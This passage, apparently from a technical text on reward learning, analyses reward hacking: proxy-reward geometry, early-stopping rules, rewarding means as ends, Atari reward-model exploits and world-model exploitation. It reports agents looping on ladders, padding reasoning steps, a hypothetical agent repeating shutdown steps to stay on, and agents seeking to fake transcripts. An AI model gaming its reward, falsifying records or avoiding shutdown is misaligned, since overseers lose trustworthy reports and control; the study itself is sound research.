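Karwowski and colleagues call the angles above projected angles. Each reward function can be written as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. The projected angle between two reward functions is the angle between their lists after removing the part of each that is perpendicular to the flat space containing the polytope. That part is removed because no change of policy can move the occupancy in its direction.

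The part that drops out is exactly a potential-based bonus, which shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Adding such a bonus of any size to the robot's true reward therefore leaves a projected angle of zero between the old and new rewards. Two rewards rank all policies the same way when the angle is zero and in opposite order when it is 180°. The angle belongs to a family of reward distances that *STARC* (2023) introduced, for which a small distance guarantees a similar ranking. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, almost all pairs of reward functions are roughly at right angles, so a proxy at 50° is much closer to the true reward than a random guess would be.

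A proxy can be unsafe to maximise completely even when its angle to the true reward is very small. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among 1,000 actions, half of them worth 0.9 and half worth nothing. The proxy assigns every action its true value except for one worthless action, which it scores at 1. The angle between the two rewards is only 4°. If the agent starts by choosing at random, steepest ascent on the proxy first raises the average true value from 0.45 to 0.898 as the agent stops choosing the other worthless actions. The true value then falls to 0 as the agent shifts entirely to the action that the proxy overrates.

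### Other shapes

The true return can fall without rising first. If the projected angle is more than 90°, the first step from inside the polytope lowers it. This happens to the robot rewarded only for cleaning. Its proxy is 121° from the true reward, and its true return falls from 2.25 almost to zero before the optimization reaches a side of the polytope.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible shapes for the true return curve: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. It stresses that an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily produce any particular one. The list comes from work on methods such as best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a proof that under such methods the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stricter, provided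 only that the true reward is bounded.

The true reward can rise again after it falls. Suppose it is 1 for answers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of proxy score, 1 again between the 99.85th and 99.95th, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is then 0.10 for a single answer, 0.41 for the best of 10 by proxy score, 0.10 for the best of 100, 0.38 for the best of 1,000, and less than 0.01 for the best of 10,000. So a designer who sees the true reward fall can't conclude that it will keep falling.

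### How often the fall happens

Karwowski and colleagues varied the optimisation pressure in two ways to find out how common the rise and fall is. The first, maximal causal entropy, adds α times the entropy (randomness) of the agent's choice to the proxy reward at each step and finds the best policy for the sum. The second, Boltzmann rationality, computes the optimal proxy values Q* and picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/α). In both cases the pressure is λ = e^(−α). As λ rises from near 0 to near 1, the agent goes from acting at random to maximising the proxy.

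They scaled returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is then

(highest true return at any λ) − (true return at λ = 1)

They computed this for four sorts of problem:

- grid worlds up to 14 squares wide, some with a safe path to the goal
- grids with a cliff along the bottom edge, which the agent may slip over
- problems with random transitions and 2 to 512 states
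- trees in which half of the final branches end the task and half lead back to the root

Each problem had two random reward functions, with a random share of their entries set to zero. One function served as the true reward. The proxies were ten blends of the two, ranging from close to the true reward to far from it. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.99.

This gave 30,400 data points, half from each measure of pressure, and the true return dropped in 19.3% of them. The two measures gave nearly the same results. A drop of any size counts, as would a decline from the very start, although the blending keeps most angles below 90°. The percentage also depends on how many distant proxies the researchers chose to include. The result shows that the effect doesn't need a carefully built example, but a designer can't use the percentage to estimate how likely a given proxy is to fail.

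Follow-up runs on random problems varied one feature at a time. The angle between the proxy and true rewards mattered most, with a correlation of 0.29 with drop height. When the proxy was more distant, the true return also tended to peak at lower optimization pressure. Drops were only slightly less severe for short-sighted agents. The number of states made no clear difference, which suggests that the problem doesn't go away in larger environments. Most drops were small, and the average in these runs was about 0.03 or less, counting runs without a drop as zero.

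### When to stop

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping before the fall. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy, where θ is at most 90°. The optimiser is about to move from policy A to policy B. Let φ be the angle between this step and the proxy direction, and let MR̂ be the projected proxy reward. The proxy gain per unit of movement is

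[Ĵ(B) − Ĵ(A)] / ‖μ_B − μ_A‖ = ‖MR̂‖ cos φ

where the double bars stand for length. The true reward could be as much as φ + θ away from the direction of the step. If φ + θ is more than 90°, then at least one of the possible true rewards falls during the step. If it isn't, none of them can. Since φ + θ exceeds 90° exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, the designer should stop at the first step for which

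[Ĵ(B) − Ĵ(A)] / ‖μ_B − μ_A‖ < sin θ × ‖MR̂‖

The designer can in principle compute everything in this test except θ. Under steepest ascent the left side never increases, so once a step is risky, all later steps are too. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that this stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path. Their printed pseudocode reverses the inequality, which would halt the agent at the start, where its gain is largest. The version here follows their Corollary 1.

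For the robot with a bonus of 2.5, the threshold is 1.07. The gain of 1.10 inside the triangle is above it, but the gain of 0.15 along the side is below it, so the robot stops with a true return of 2.80 instead of falling to 0. In the example with 1,000 actions, the rule stops the agent at 0.898, just before the collapse.

With a bonus of 1.5, the threshold is 0.64, and the gain falls from 0.80 inside the triangle to 0.24 along the side. The rule stops this robot too, at a true return of 3.96, although continuing would have raised it to 9. The angle alone doesn't determine which side of the proxy the true reward is on. If the true reward were 53.5° away on the other side, the true return would have fallen as the robot moved up. Even with the exact angle, the rule lets the robot reach its best policy only for bonuses up to 1, although every bonus below 2.11 is harmless.

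### What stopping costs

In the experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it also gave up a lot of true reward compared with optimising the proxy fully. The average loss was about 10% in random problems, 20% in trees, 30% in open grids, 41% in grids with a safe path and 44% in grids with a cliff. The median loss in random problems was only about 0.1%, so a minority of large losses accounts for the 10% average. In some runs, stopping early increased true reward, by as much as 62%.

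For the runs in which a drop did occur, Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a line relating the size of the drop to the reward lost by stopping early. The line crosses zero at a drop of about 0.21, so on average stopping early increased the reward only when it prevented a loss of more than a fifth of the range from the worst policy to the best. Drops that large were uncommon. The fit is loose, with drop size explaining 23% of the variation, but it supports their advice to use the rule where avoiding a drop matters much more than performing well.

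Another option is to use the stopping point to learn more about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that trains until the next step is risky, consults an expensive source such as an expert to get a better proxy and a smaller θ, and then continues training. If the consultations shrink θ towards zero, the procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many of them. The robot with a bonus of 1.5 shows why this could work well. When training stops at the side of the triangle, the only open question is whether the robot should rest or spill in a clean room, and the designer could answer that immediately.

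### Knowing the angle

All of this depends on a bound on θ, which the experimenters could calculate because they had written both rewards. For a learned reward, Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the learning method and the amount of data, or by having experts score some behaviour directly. A bound that is too large reduces performance but is safe, whereas with one that is too small, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

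How small the bound can safely be depends on the problem. With the bonus of 2.5, any bound above 7.9° stops the robot in time, even though the true angle is 78.5°. A bound of 5° would let the true return fall to 0.

In an online forum discussion of the paper, one reader raised a related worry with the example of a game character that earns points for moving right. Early in training, moving right makes the character more likely to fall into the first pit, and later it learns to jump over the pit. A reward for falling into pits would therefore rise and then fall. A rule that guarded against every such reward would stop training before the character cleared the first obstacle. Another reader replied that a bound on the angle excludes true rewards so opposed to the proxy. That is right, but the rule is then useful only if the designer can justify a fairly tight bound.

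A more basic objection in the same discussion was that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. When officials pay for dead snakes and people respond by breeding snakes, the payment works for hunting but fails completely for breeding, which is different from being slightly inaccurate throughout. One author replied that the projected angle gives equal weight to every state and action, however rarely it occurs. Two rewards can therefore be far apart even if they match on everything people normally do.

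This reply extends the geometric explanation to the snake farms, but it doesn't help the officials. They would probably estimate the angle from the hunting they had seen, and so get a bound that was much too small. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can apply the rule in an unfamiliar environment, but it doesn't undermine the explanation of why the true return rises and then falls.

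### Do real algorithms follow this path?

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow steepest ascent, because it resembles gradient-based optimisation. But training a neural network changes its parameters, and a small change in parameters can cause a large change in occupancy. Even among methods that work with occupancies, the steepest direction depends on how one measures distance. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çayci and Montúfar, 2024) analyses a method that uses a statistical measure of distance, under which a given change counts for more when the action is rare. The method's path curves through the inside of the polytope instead of running straight into a face.

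The true return can also rise and then fall along a curved path. Under Boltzmann rationality, the robot with a bonus of 2.5 never reaches the side of the triangle at any pressure below the maximum. Its true return rises from 2.25 to about 2.48 and then falls towards 0. Under steepest ascent, the true return follows the same pattern but peaks at 2.80, and the best stopping point is different. The safety of the stopping rule doesn't depend on the path, because the rule tests each step separately. However, it may stop the agent earlier than necessary if the gain per unit of movement goes up and down.

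Computing the occupancies is also difficult. The number of policies that never randomise grows exponentially with the number of states, so exact projection onto the polytope's faces was infeasible even in these experiments, and the researchers approximated it with their two measures of pressure. A language model would have far more states, since every possible text would be one.

In language-model training, the rise may also end for a reason unrelated to faces. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* studies an idealised model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, and the training data contain M comparisons, then the gain in true reward over the base policy is at most

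σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7. Letting the divergence grow beyond 8.7 then can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better answers. A limit of this kind explains why the curve flattens. For the true reward to fall, the proxy must also favour answers that are worse than those it gives up.

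### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The geometric account describes one mechanism, and Goodhart's law covers several. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They sort these effects by cause:

| Variant | Why the relationship collapses | Example |
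|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors in its favour | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship doesn't hold | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit |
| Causal | An intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal | A teacher who alters the marks |
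| Adversarial | Someone with different aims responds to the proxy | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes the regressional variant as the easiest to address because Bayes' rule can correct for it. When errors are normal and independent of the true value, this variant can't by itself make the true return fall. *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

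The robot's slide towards spilling resembles the extremal variant in one respect, which is that a robot acting at random would hardly ever behave as this one does on the side of the triangle. However, the relationship between the two rewards is the same everywhere in the triangle, because both returns are linear over it, and only the moves open to the robot change at the side. The slide is also partly causal, because the robot creates the dirt that it is then rewarded for cleaning. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. A designer may therefore learn more from asking what the agent would have to give up to raise the proxy further than from deciding which variant applies.

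Their definition also covers cases in which nothing goes wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a Goodhart effect "benign" when the correlation between proxy and true value disappears while the true value keeps rising. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normal with variance 1. Among options with a proxy score above 10, the correlation is only about 0.14, but the average true value is about 5.1, compared with 0 for the whole population. A designer who stopped as soon as the correlation weakened would lose most of that gain. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* similarly questions whether the original law was about the regressional variant, and finds the adversarial category too broad to be of much use.

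Gao and colleagues applied the four variants to their reward models. Their causal example was that informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model could learn to favour length. Optimising against that reward model would then produce longer answers that are no better. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they judged their 2022 models too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The OpenAI agents that looked for ways to fake their own transcripts in July 2026 came much closer to such deliberate manipulation.

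The polytope model fits the adversarial variant least well. It assumes fixed transition probabilities, and therefore a fixed set of achievable occupancies. If people or other agents change their behaviour in response to the proxy, the polytope's faces move, and the guarantee for a stopping point calculated from the old faces no longer holds.

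## What happens when a means is rewarded as an end?

The geometry of occupancies explains how a tilted proxy fails, but not why a proxy would tilt in a harmful direction. One common reason is that people give credit for progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that watches her can't tell whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them but eats them for her health. It should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

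A state can have high value solely because it leads to reward later. If the designer uses that value as the state's reward, the agent collects it at every step it spends there, even if the later reward never arrives.

### Reward mixed with value

Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average true reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. Let ρ* be the highest average that any policy achieves. The value of a state is then how far the best policy gets ahead of that average when it starts there:

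V*(s) = E[ (R(s₀) − ρ*) + (R(s₁) − ρ*) + … ], with s₀ = s

Formally, this is the limit of the discounted sum as γ approaches 1. A proxy conflates reward and value to degree β, where β is above 0 and at most 1, if there are constants c > 0 and k such that in every state

cR̂(s) + k = (1 − β)R(s) + βV*(s)

The constants allow for a harmless change of scale and zero point. At β = 1 the proxy is the value function, and as β approaches 0 the proxy approaches the true reward.

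### Three states

The example has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with reward M. At each step, the agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state takes it to the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always takes it to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

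With ε = 1/100 and M = 20, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps per cycle in the common state and one at each goal. It earns 19 per 102-step cycle, or about 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that moves to the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1 per step, the worst possible.

To find the values, set the common state's value to 0. An agent there falls behind the best average by 0.186 per step for about 100 steps before it reaches the instrumental goal, so being at that goal already is worth 18.63. The terminal goal is worth 20 − 0.186 = 19.81. The two goals have almost the same value, although one costs 1 and the other earns 20. Mixing these values into the reward gives:

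| Degree β | Proxy reward at instrumental goal | Proxy reward at terminal goal | Average proxy reward, cycling | Average proxy reward, staying | True average of the proxy's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 | −1 |

At β ≈ 0.061, the best policy for the proxy switches from cycling to staying. The proxy's reward for the instrumental goal is then 0.20 instead of −1, and its rewards for the other two states are almost correct. In the space of state-visit frequencies, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is only 2.9°. No policy can visit the terminal goal often, so the achievable visit frequencies form a very flat triangle, and a small tilt in the reward is enough to make a different corner optimal.

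For large M and small ε, the switch happens at roughly β = ε + 1/M. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result for any degree of conflation above zero. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average of a proxy with at least that much conflation has an average true reward of −1. For β = 0.1, their proof requires M above 900, but in the example with ε = 1/100, the agent already stays at the instrumental goal when M is 12.

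This "severe misalignment" is severe relative to the average rewards the agent could have achieved, which range only from −1 to 0.186. The loss in average reward isn't out of proportion to the proxy's error, because it can't exceed the gap between the proxy's largest overestimate and its largest underestimate across all states. At the switching point, that gap is 1.21 and the loss is 1.19. When good rewards are rare, an error that looks small next to a reward of 20 can be as large as the whole range of achievable averages.

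### What makes the example fragile

Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to two features. The agent can't visit the high-reward state often, but it can freely visit another state that has high value even though its own reward is well below average.

Both features are necessary here. Without the first, which ε controls, the agent would always leave the common state after one step, reach the terminal goal every third step, and average 6.33. Staying at the instrumental goal would then not be the better policy even with full conflation (β = 1). Without the second, the agent couldn't stay at the instrumental goal. It would have to go through it to reach the terminal goal, and the proxy's credit for progress would do no harm.

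The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, since a real proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture with the same β in every state. For realistic cases they argue informally, using hypothetical examples. One is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, whose patients practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A proxy that rewards each short success gives the therapist a reason to repeat the short exercises forever, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. Another is an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. If the proxy rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

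Both stories have the two features, but they also assume that nobody corrects the proxy. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning company would fix the therapist once it noticed the behaviour. They worry that the agent would then find another intermediate goal to repeat, which would need its own fix.

### How people's choices produce the error

A designer can make this mistake by hand, as with the bonus that sent the simulated bicycle round in circles. Learning the reward from people's choices can produce it automatically. In the usual method, an algorithm fits a reward model to people's choices between short clips of behaviour, as it would with a language model's answers. It assumes that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards in it, and that a person picks clip A over clip B with probability

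σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

People also care about where a clip leads. A chess player comparing two sequences of moves will look at the final positions, even if neither sequence ends the game. Suppose the person scores a one-step clip by the reward of its first state plus the value of its second state.

In the three-state example, suppose both clips start at the instrumental goal, and one moves to the terminal goal while the other stays. The values differ by 1.19, so the person picks the clip that moves 77% of the time. To reproduce that percentage, the algorithm has to set the terminal goal's reward 1.19 above the instrumental goal's, although the true difference is 21. Now suppose both clips start in the common state and only one reaches the instrumental goal. The person almost always prefers that clip, and the algorithm has to set the instrumental goal's reward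 18.63 above the common state's, although the instrumental goal's true reward is lower.

The learned reward is therefore V* plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove this for any problem with unlimited data in which every comparison is between two steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states together. In the three-state example, the agent that maximises this reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 at ε = 1/100.

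The proof depends on the fitted model counting the reward of the last state in each clip. If the model left that state out, the two clips would always score the same and it would learn nothing from the choices between them. Marklund and colleagues expect that with longer clips the algorithm would learn a blend of reward and value, leading to severe misalignment, but they don't prove this. Longer clips might reduce the problem, since they contain more rewards but still only one final state.

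### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known example comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. A neural network, the reward model, learned the reward from comparisons of 1.7-second clips, and the agents also had recordings of expert play. Normally, new comparisons kept correcting the reward model during training. As a test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new agent on it. In three games, including Montezuma's Revenge, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

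In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that the proxy reward is high in a video of the agent moving up the ladder, which suggests that the reward model had learned to reward getting close to the key. The game also has both features of the three-state example, because the agent can collect the key's reward only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

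It is less clear that human foresight caused the error. Van Roy describes people making the comparisons, but in most of the experiments a program labelled the clips by their game scores, and in this game those labels worked much better than human ones. The best run therefore probably used the program, which doesn't look ahead. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing instead. A label can show that a clip containing a reward is better without showing which of its 25 steps earned the reward, so the model may also assign reward to the steps just before it. The agent gets stuck in the same way, but a better model of human choice wouldn't prevent it.

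The runs with human labels give better evidence of foresight. Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators still favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In the games that require exploration, the annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, so continued human feedback seems to have remedied it in these games.

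### A choice model with room for beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose changing the model of how people choose. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of its rewards plus a value for the state where it ends:

R(s₀,a₀) + … + R(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The algorithm learns both R and V from the choices, then gives the agent only R. V stands for what the person expects to happen next, and it doesn't need to be accurate.

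Comparing clips that end in the same state can separate the two. In the three-state example, one clip might go from the common state through the instrumental goal to the terminal goal, while another starts at the instrumental goal, stays there for a step and then moves to the terminal goal. Both clips end in the same state, so V cancels. The rewards before the end total −1 for the first clip and −2 for the second, so the person prefers the first. This preference implies that a step at the instrumental goal is worse than a step in the common state, the opposite of the usual method's result.

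Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned reward ranks futures as the person does, under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to express the person's preferences between possible futures. The person must also prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person can have false beliefs about the world when imagining these futures, as long as they apply the same beliefs to every clip and the clip doesn't permanently change how often each state occurs.

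The test used a five-by-five grid and two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so put a high value on the other corners. The method recovered the same reward function from both people, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 choices. The conditions favored the method, because the simulated people chose exactly as the fitted model assumed.

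Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because the values then dominated the choices. Showing only pairs of clips that end in the same state largely avoided this slowdown. A designer could use such pairs with the usual method too, since the values cancel whichever model the algorithm fits. In a complex task, though, it may be hard to find enough of them.

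If people ignore what comes after a clip, the new model can set V to zero and still learn the right reward. It can fail if people judge how good each action was and hold false beliefs about the world. Marklund and colleagues warn that even when the model is right, separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult. In their example, a small failure to separate them is enough to cause the worst outcome.

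### Paying for progress once

A designer can reward progress without this risk by using differences in value, as in potential-based shaping. In the three-state example, the agent would gain 18.63 for reaching the instrumental goal and 1.19 for moving on to the terminal goal, then lose 19.81 on returning to the common state. These amounts sum to zero over a cycle, apart from rounding. If the agent stays at the instrumental goal, its value doesn't change, so it earns no bonus and still loses 1 per step. The proxy that uses value as the reward would add 18.63 at each of those steps.

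Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that learning from human choices often produces something close to this safe version. They assume that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The algorithm then learns the advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest. Using the exact advantage as a reward is the same as shaping with V* as the potential, so it keeps the optimal policies. Unlike in the theorem about learned value, this reward depends on the action as well as the state, whereas the reward model in the Atari experiments saw only the screen.

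Errors in a learned advantage can bring the loops back. If the best action in some states gets a score slightly above zero, the agent may find a loop with a positive total and repeat it instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will want to finish even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better.

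An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step avoids the problem because it doesn't add up scores over time. Knox and colleagues note that chatbot developers do something similar when they train each reply as if it were the whole task. The problem can arise when scores are added up over many steps. According to *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), a language model that earns a score for each reasoning step can collect a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that pad their mathematics with correct but needless steps without getting more answers right.

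If a step's score reflects how promising the solution looks so far, it acts as a value, and summing the scores repeats the mistake in the three-state example. Ten steps that each score 0.8 earn 8, and twenty earn 16, even if the last ten add nothing. One remedy in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* is to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The intermediate scores then cancel, so padding the solution with equally good steps earns nothing extra.

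## What if the model of the world is wrong instead of the reward?

A planner usually has to estimate its transition model from data. Even with the correct reward, it can then choose a policy that earns a high return only in the model. Researchers call this model exploitation.

The cleaning robot can learn a wrong model of the world when it has too little data, even if its reward is correct. Suppose it has the true reward, 1 for each step of rest in a clean room, and γ = 0.9. Cleaning a dirty room now works only 90% of the time. If the robot waits instead, a person has a 20% chance of tidying the room at each step. The robot has tried cleaning a hundred times and succeeded ninety times. It has waited only once, and a person happened to tidy the room. A model that copies these frequencies predicts that a person will tidy the room every time the robot waits.

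If the room becomes clean with probability q at each step and the robot then rests, its value in the dirty room satisfies V = 0.9 × [10q + (1 − q)V], which gives

V = 9q / (0.1 + 0.9q)

In the model, waiting is worth 9 and cleaning 8.90, so the robot waits. In reality, q is 0.2 for waiting, and the return is 6.43. This is the optimizer's curse again: the planner picks the action that looks best by chance. A robot that kept updating its model would soon detect the error, but one that plans from fixed data would not. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that robot controllers optimised in simulation routinely exploit differences between simulated and real physics in the same way.

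### How prediction errors add up

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. (Formally, δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities.) For a fixed policy, write V for its true value and V̂ for its value in the model. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

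V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂)V + γ Σ P̂(V − V̂)

where both sums run over next states. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving a share δ of the probability changes the first sum by at most δ/(1−γ). The second sum is an average of value errors, so it is at most L, the largest value error in any state. Hence L ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γL, and

L ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

This is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration. An error of ε in the reward would add only ε/(1−γ), which has one factor of the effective horizon. An error in the transitions adds more because it can happen at any step and then affect every later reward.

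At long horizons, the lemma can allow an error larger than the highest possible return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the recursion, which lets the model misplace a new share δ of the probability at every step. After 1/δ steps, it would have misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states instead. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains. Only the part that no longer overlaps can cause an error, and that part is worth at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted steps gives

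L ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

With δ = 0.01, the two versions compare as follows:

| γ | Highest possible return | Simple bound on L | Tight bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches the tight bound. An agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the model predicts a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. The false risk acts like extra discounting, and at γ = 0.99 it shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

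These bounds limit the error in evaluating a single policy. A planner that picks the best policy in the model can lose up to twice as much, which follows from the same three-part sum that bounds the loss from a wrong reward. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, twice the tight bound is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so even a model that is 99% accurate at every step gives almost no guarantee on the planner's loss.

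### Exploitable pairs of models

A bound on the loss doesn't tell a designer whether the model ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adapts the definition of a hackable pair. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a reward and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′)

It also proves a counterpart to the unhackability theorem. If the set of policies contains an open set, two models that are not exploitable must rank all policies the same way, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. As with rewards, the result still holds when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

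The geometric proof for rewards doesn't work when the model is wrong. It relies on each policy having one occupancy, with both returns linear in it. With two models, each policy has a different occupancy in each, so the returns can't be compared as linear functions on a single polytope. The proof for finite lists of policies also fails, because it gradually turns a reward into its negative, and the negative of a transition model would contain negative probabilities.

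What does carry over is the proof that treats return as a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Return has this form because, for a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations, one per state. For example, suppose the robot cleans with probability p when the room is dirty and waits otherwise. Then q is 0.2 + 0.7p in reality and 1 − 0.1p in the model, and the returns are

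true: (1.8 + 6.3p)/(0.28 + 0.63p)

model: (9 − 0.9p)/(1 − 0.09p)

The true return rises with p while the return in the model falls, so the model reverses every pair of these policies.

As before, if a small change in policy raises one return and lowers the other, the two returns rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. The harder step is to show that the rankings agree if the open set contains no such change.

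In that case, the two returns rise fastest in the same direction throughout the open set. The returns are ratios of polynomials, and an equation between such functions that holds on an open set holds wherever both sides are defined, so the directions also agree for every policy that gives each action some probability. Policies with equal return under one model form a connected surface, and the other model's return is constant on that surface. One return is therefore an increasing function of the other, so the two models rank all policies alike.

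### Exploitation and hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows that every exploitable pair of models yields a hackable pair of rewards. Suppose π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model. The construction uses a new reward that equals, for each state and action, the true occupancy under π′ minus the true occupancy under π. In the real environment, π′ beats π on this reward by the squared distance between their occupancies, so the original and new rewards form a hackable pair.

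This link is weaker than it sounds, because the construction works for any π and π′ with different true returns, whether or not a model reverses their order.

Some reward errors can't be reproduced by any error in the transition model. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for pressing a left button and another gives 1 for pressing a right button, whatever the state. The two functions rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. But under either function, each policy's return is the same in every transition model, so no error in the model could reverse the ranking.

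For a finite list of policies, there is generally a proxy reward that ranks them differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. The same is not guaranteed for models of the world. Consider an example with two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1, where the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the state. One policy always matches, one never does, and one always takes action 0. Because the starting state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the third policy earns less than the first and more than the second, however the world moves between states. Every model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order.

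A planner would pick the best of these three policies using any model, so this isn't bad news for a designer. The counterexample rules out a general existence theorem but doesn't show that finite lists of policies are dangerous. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which finite lists allow a model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking without reversing the order of any two.

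### A safe horizon

A reversal between two policies with almost equal returns does little harm, so the paper also defines a relaxed notion of exploitability. Two models are ε-exploitable if some policy π beats another policy π′ by more than ε in one model and loses to it by more than ε in the other.

Adding those two inequalities shows that the models must disagree about the returns of π and π′ by more than 2ε in total. The tight simulation lemma caps the disagreement about each policy. If that cap is at most ε, no ε-exploitation is possible. With h = 1/(1−γ) for the effective horizon, the cap is

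h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

Setting this equal to ε and solving the resulting quadratic gives the safe horizon for rewards between 0 and 1:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √200.25 ≈ 14.15, so H ≈ (1.5 + 14.15)/2 ≈ 7.8 steps, or γ ≈ 0.87. The simpler rule √(ε/δ) gives a slightly lower figure, √50 ≈ 7.1. The table keeps ε at 0.5:

| Model error δ | Safe horizon H | Simple rule √(ε/δ) |
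|---|---|---|
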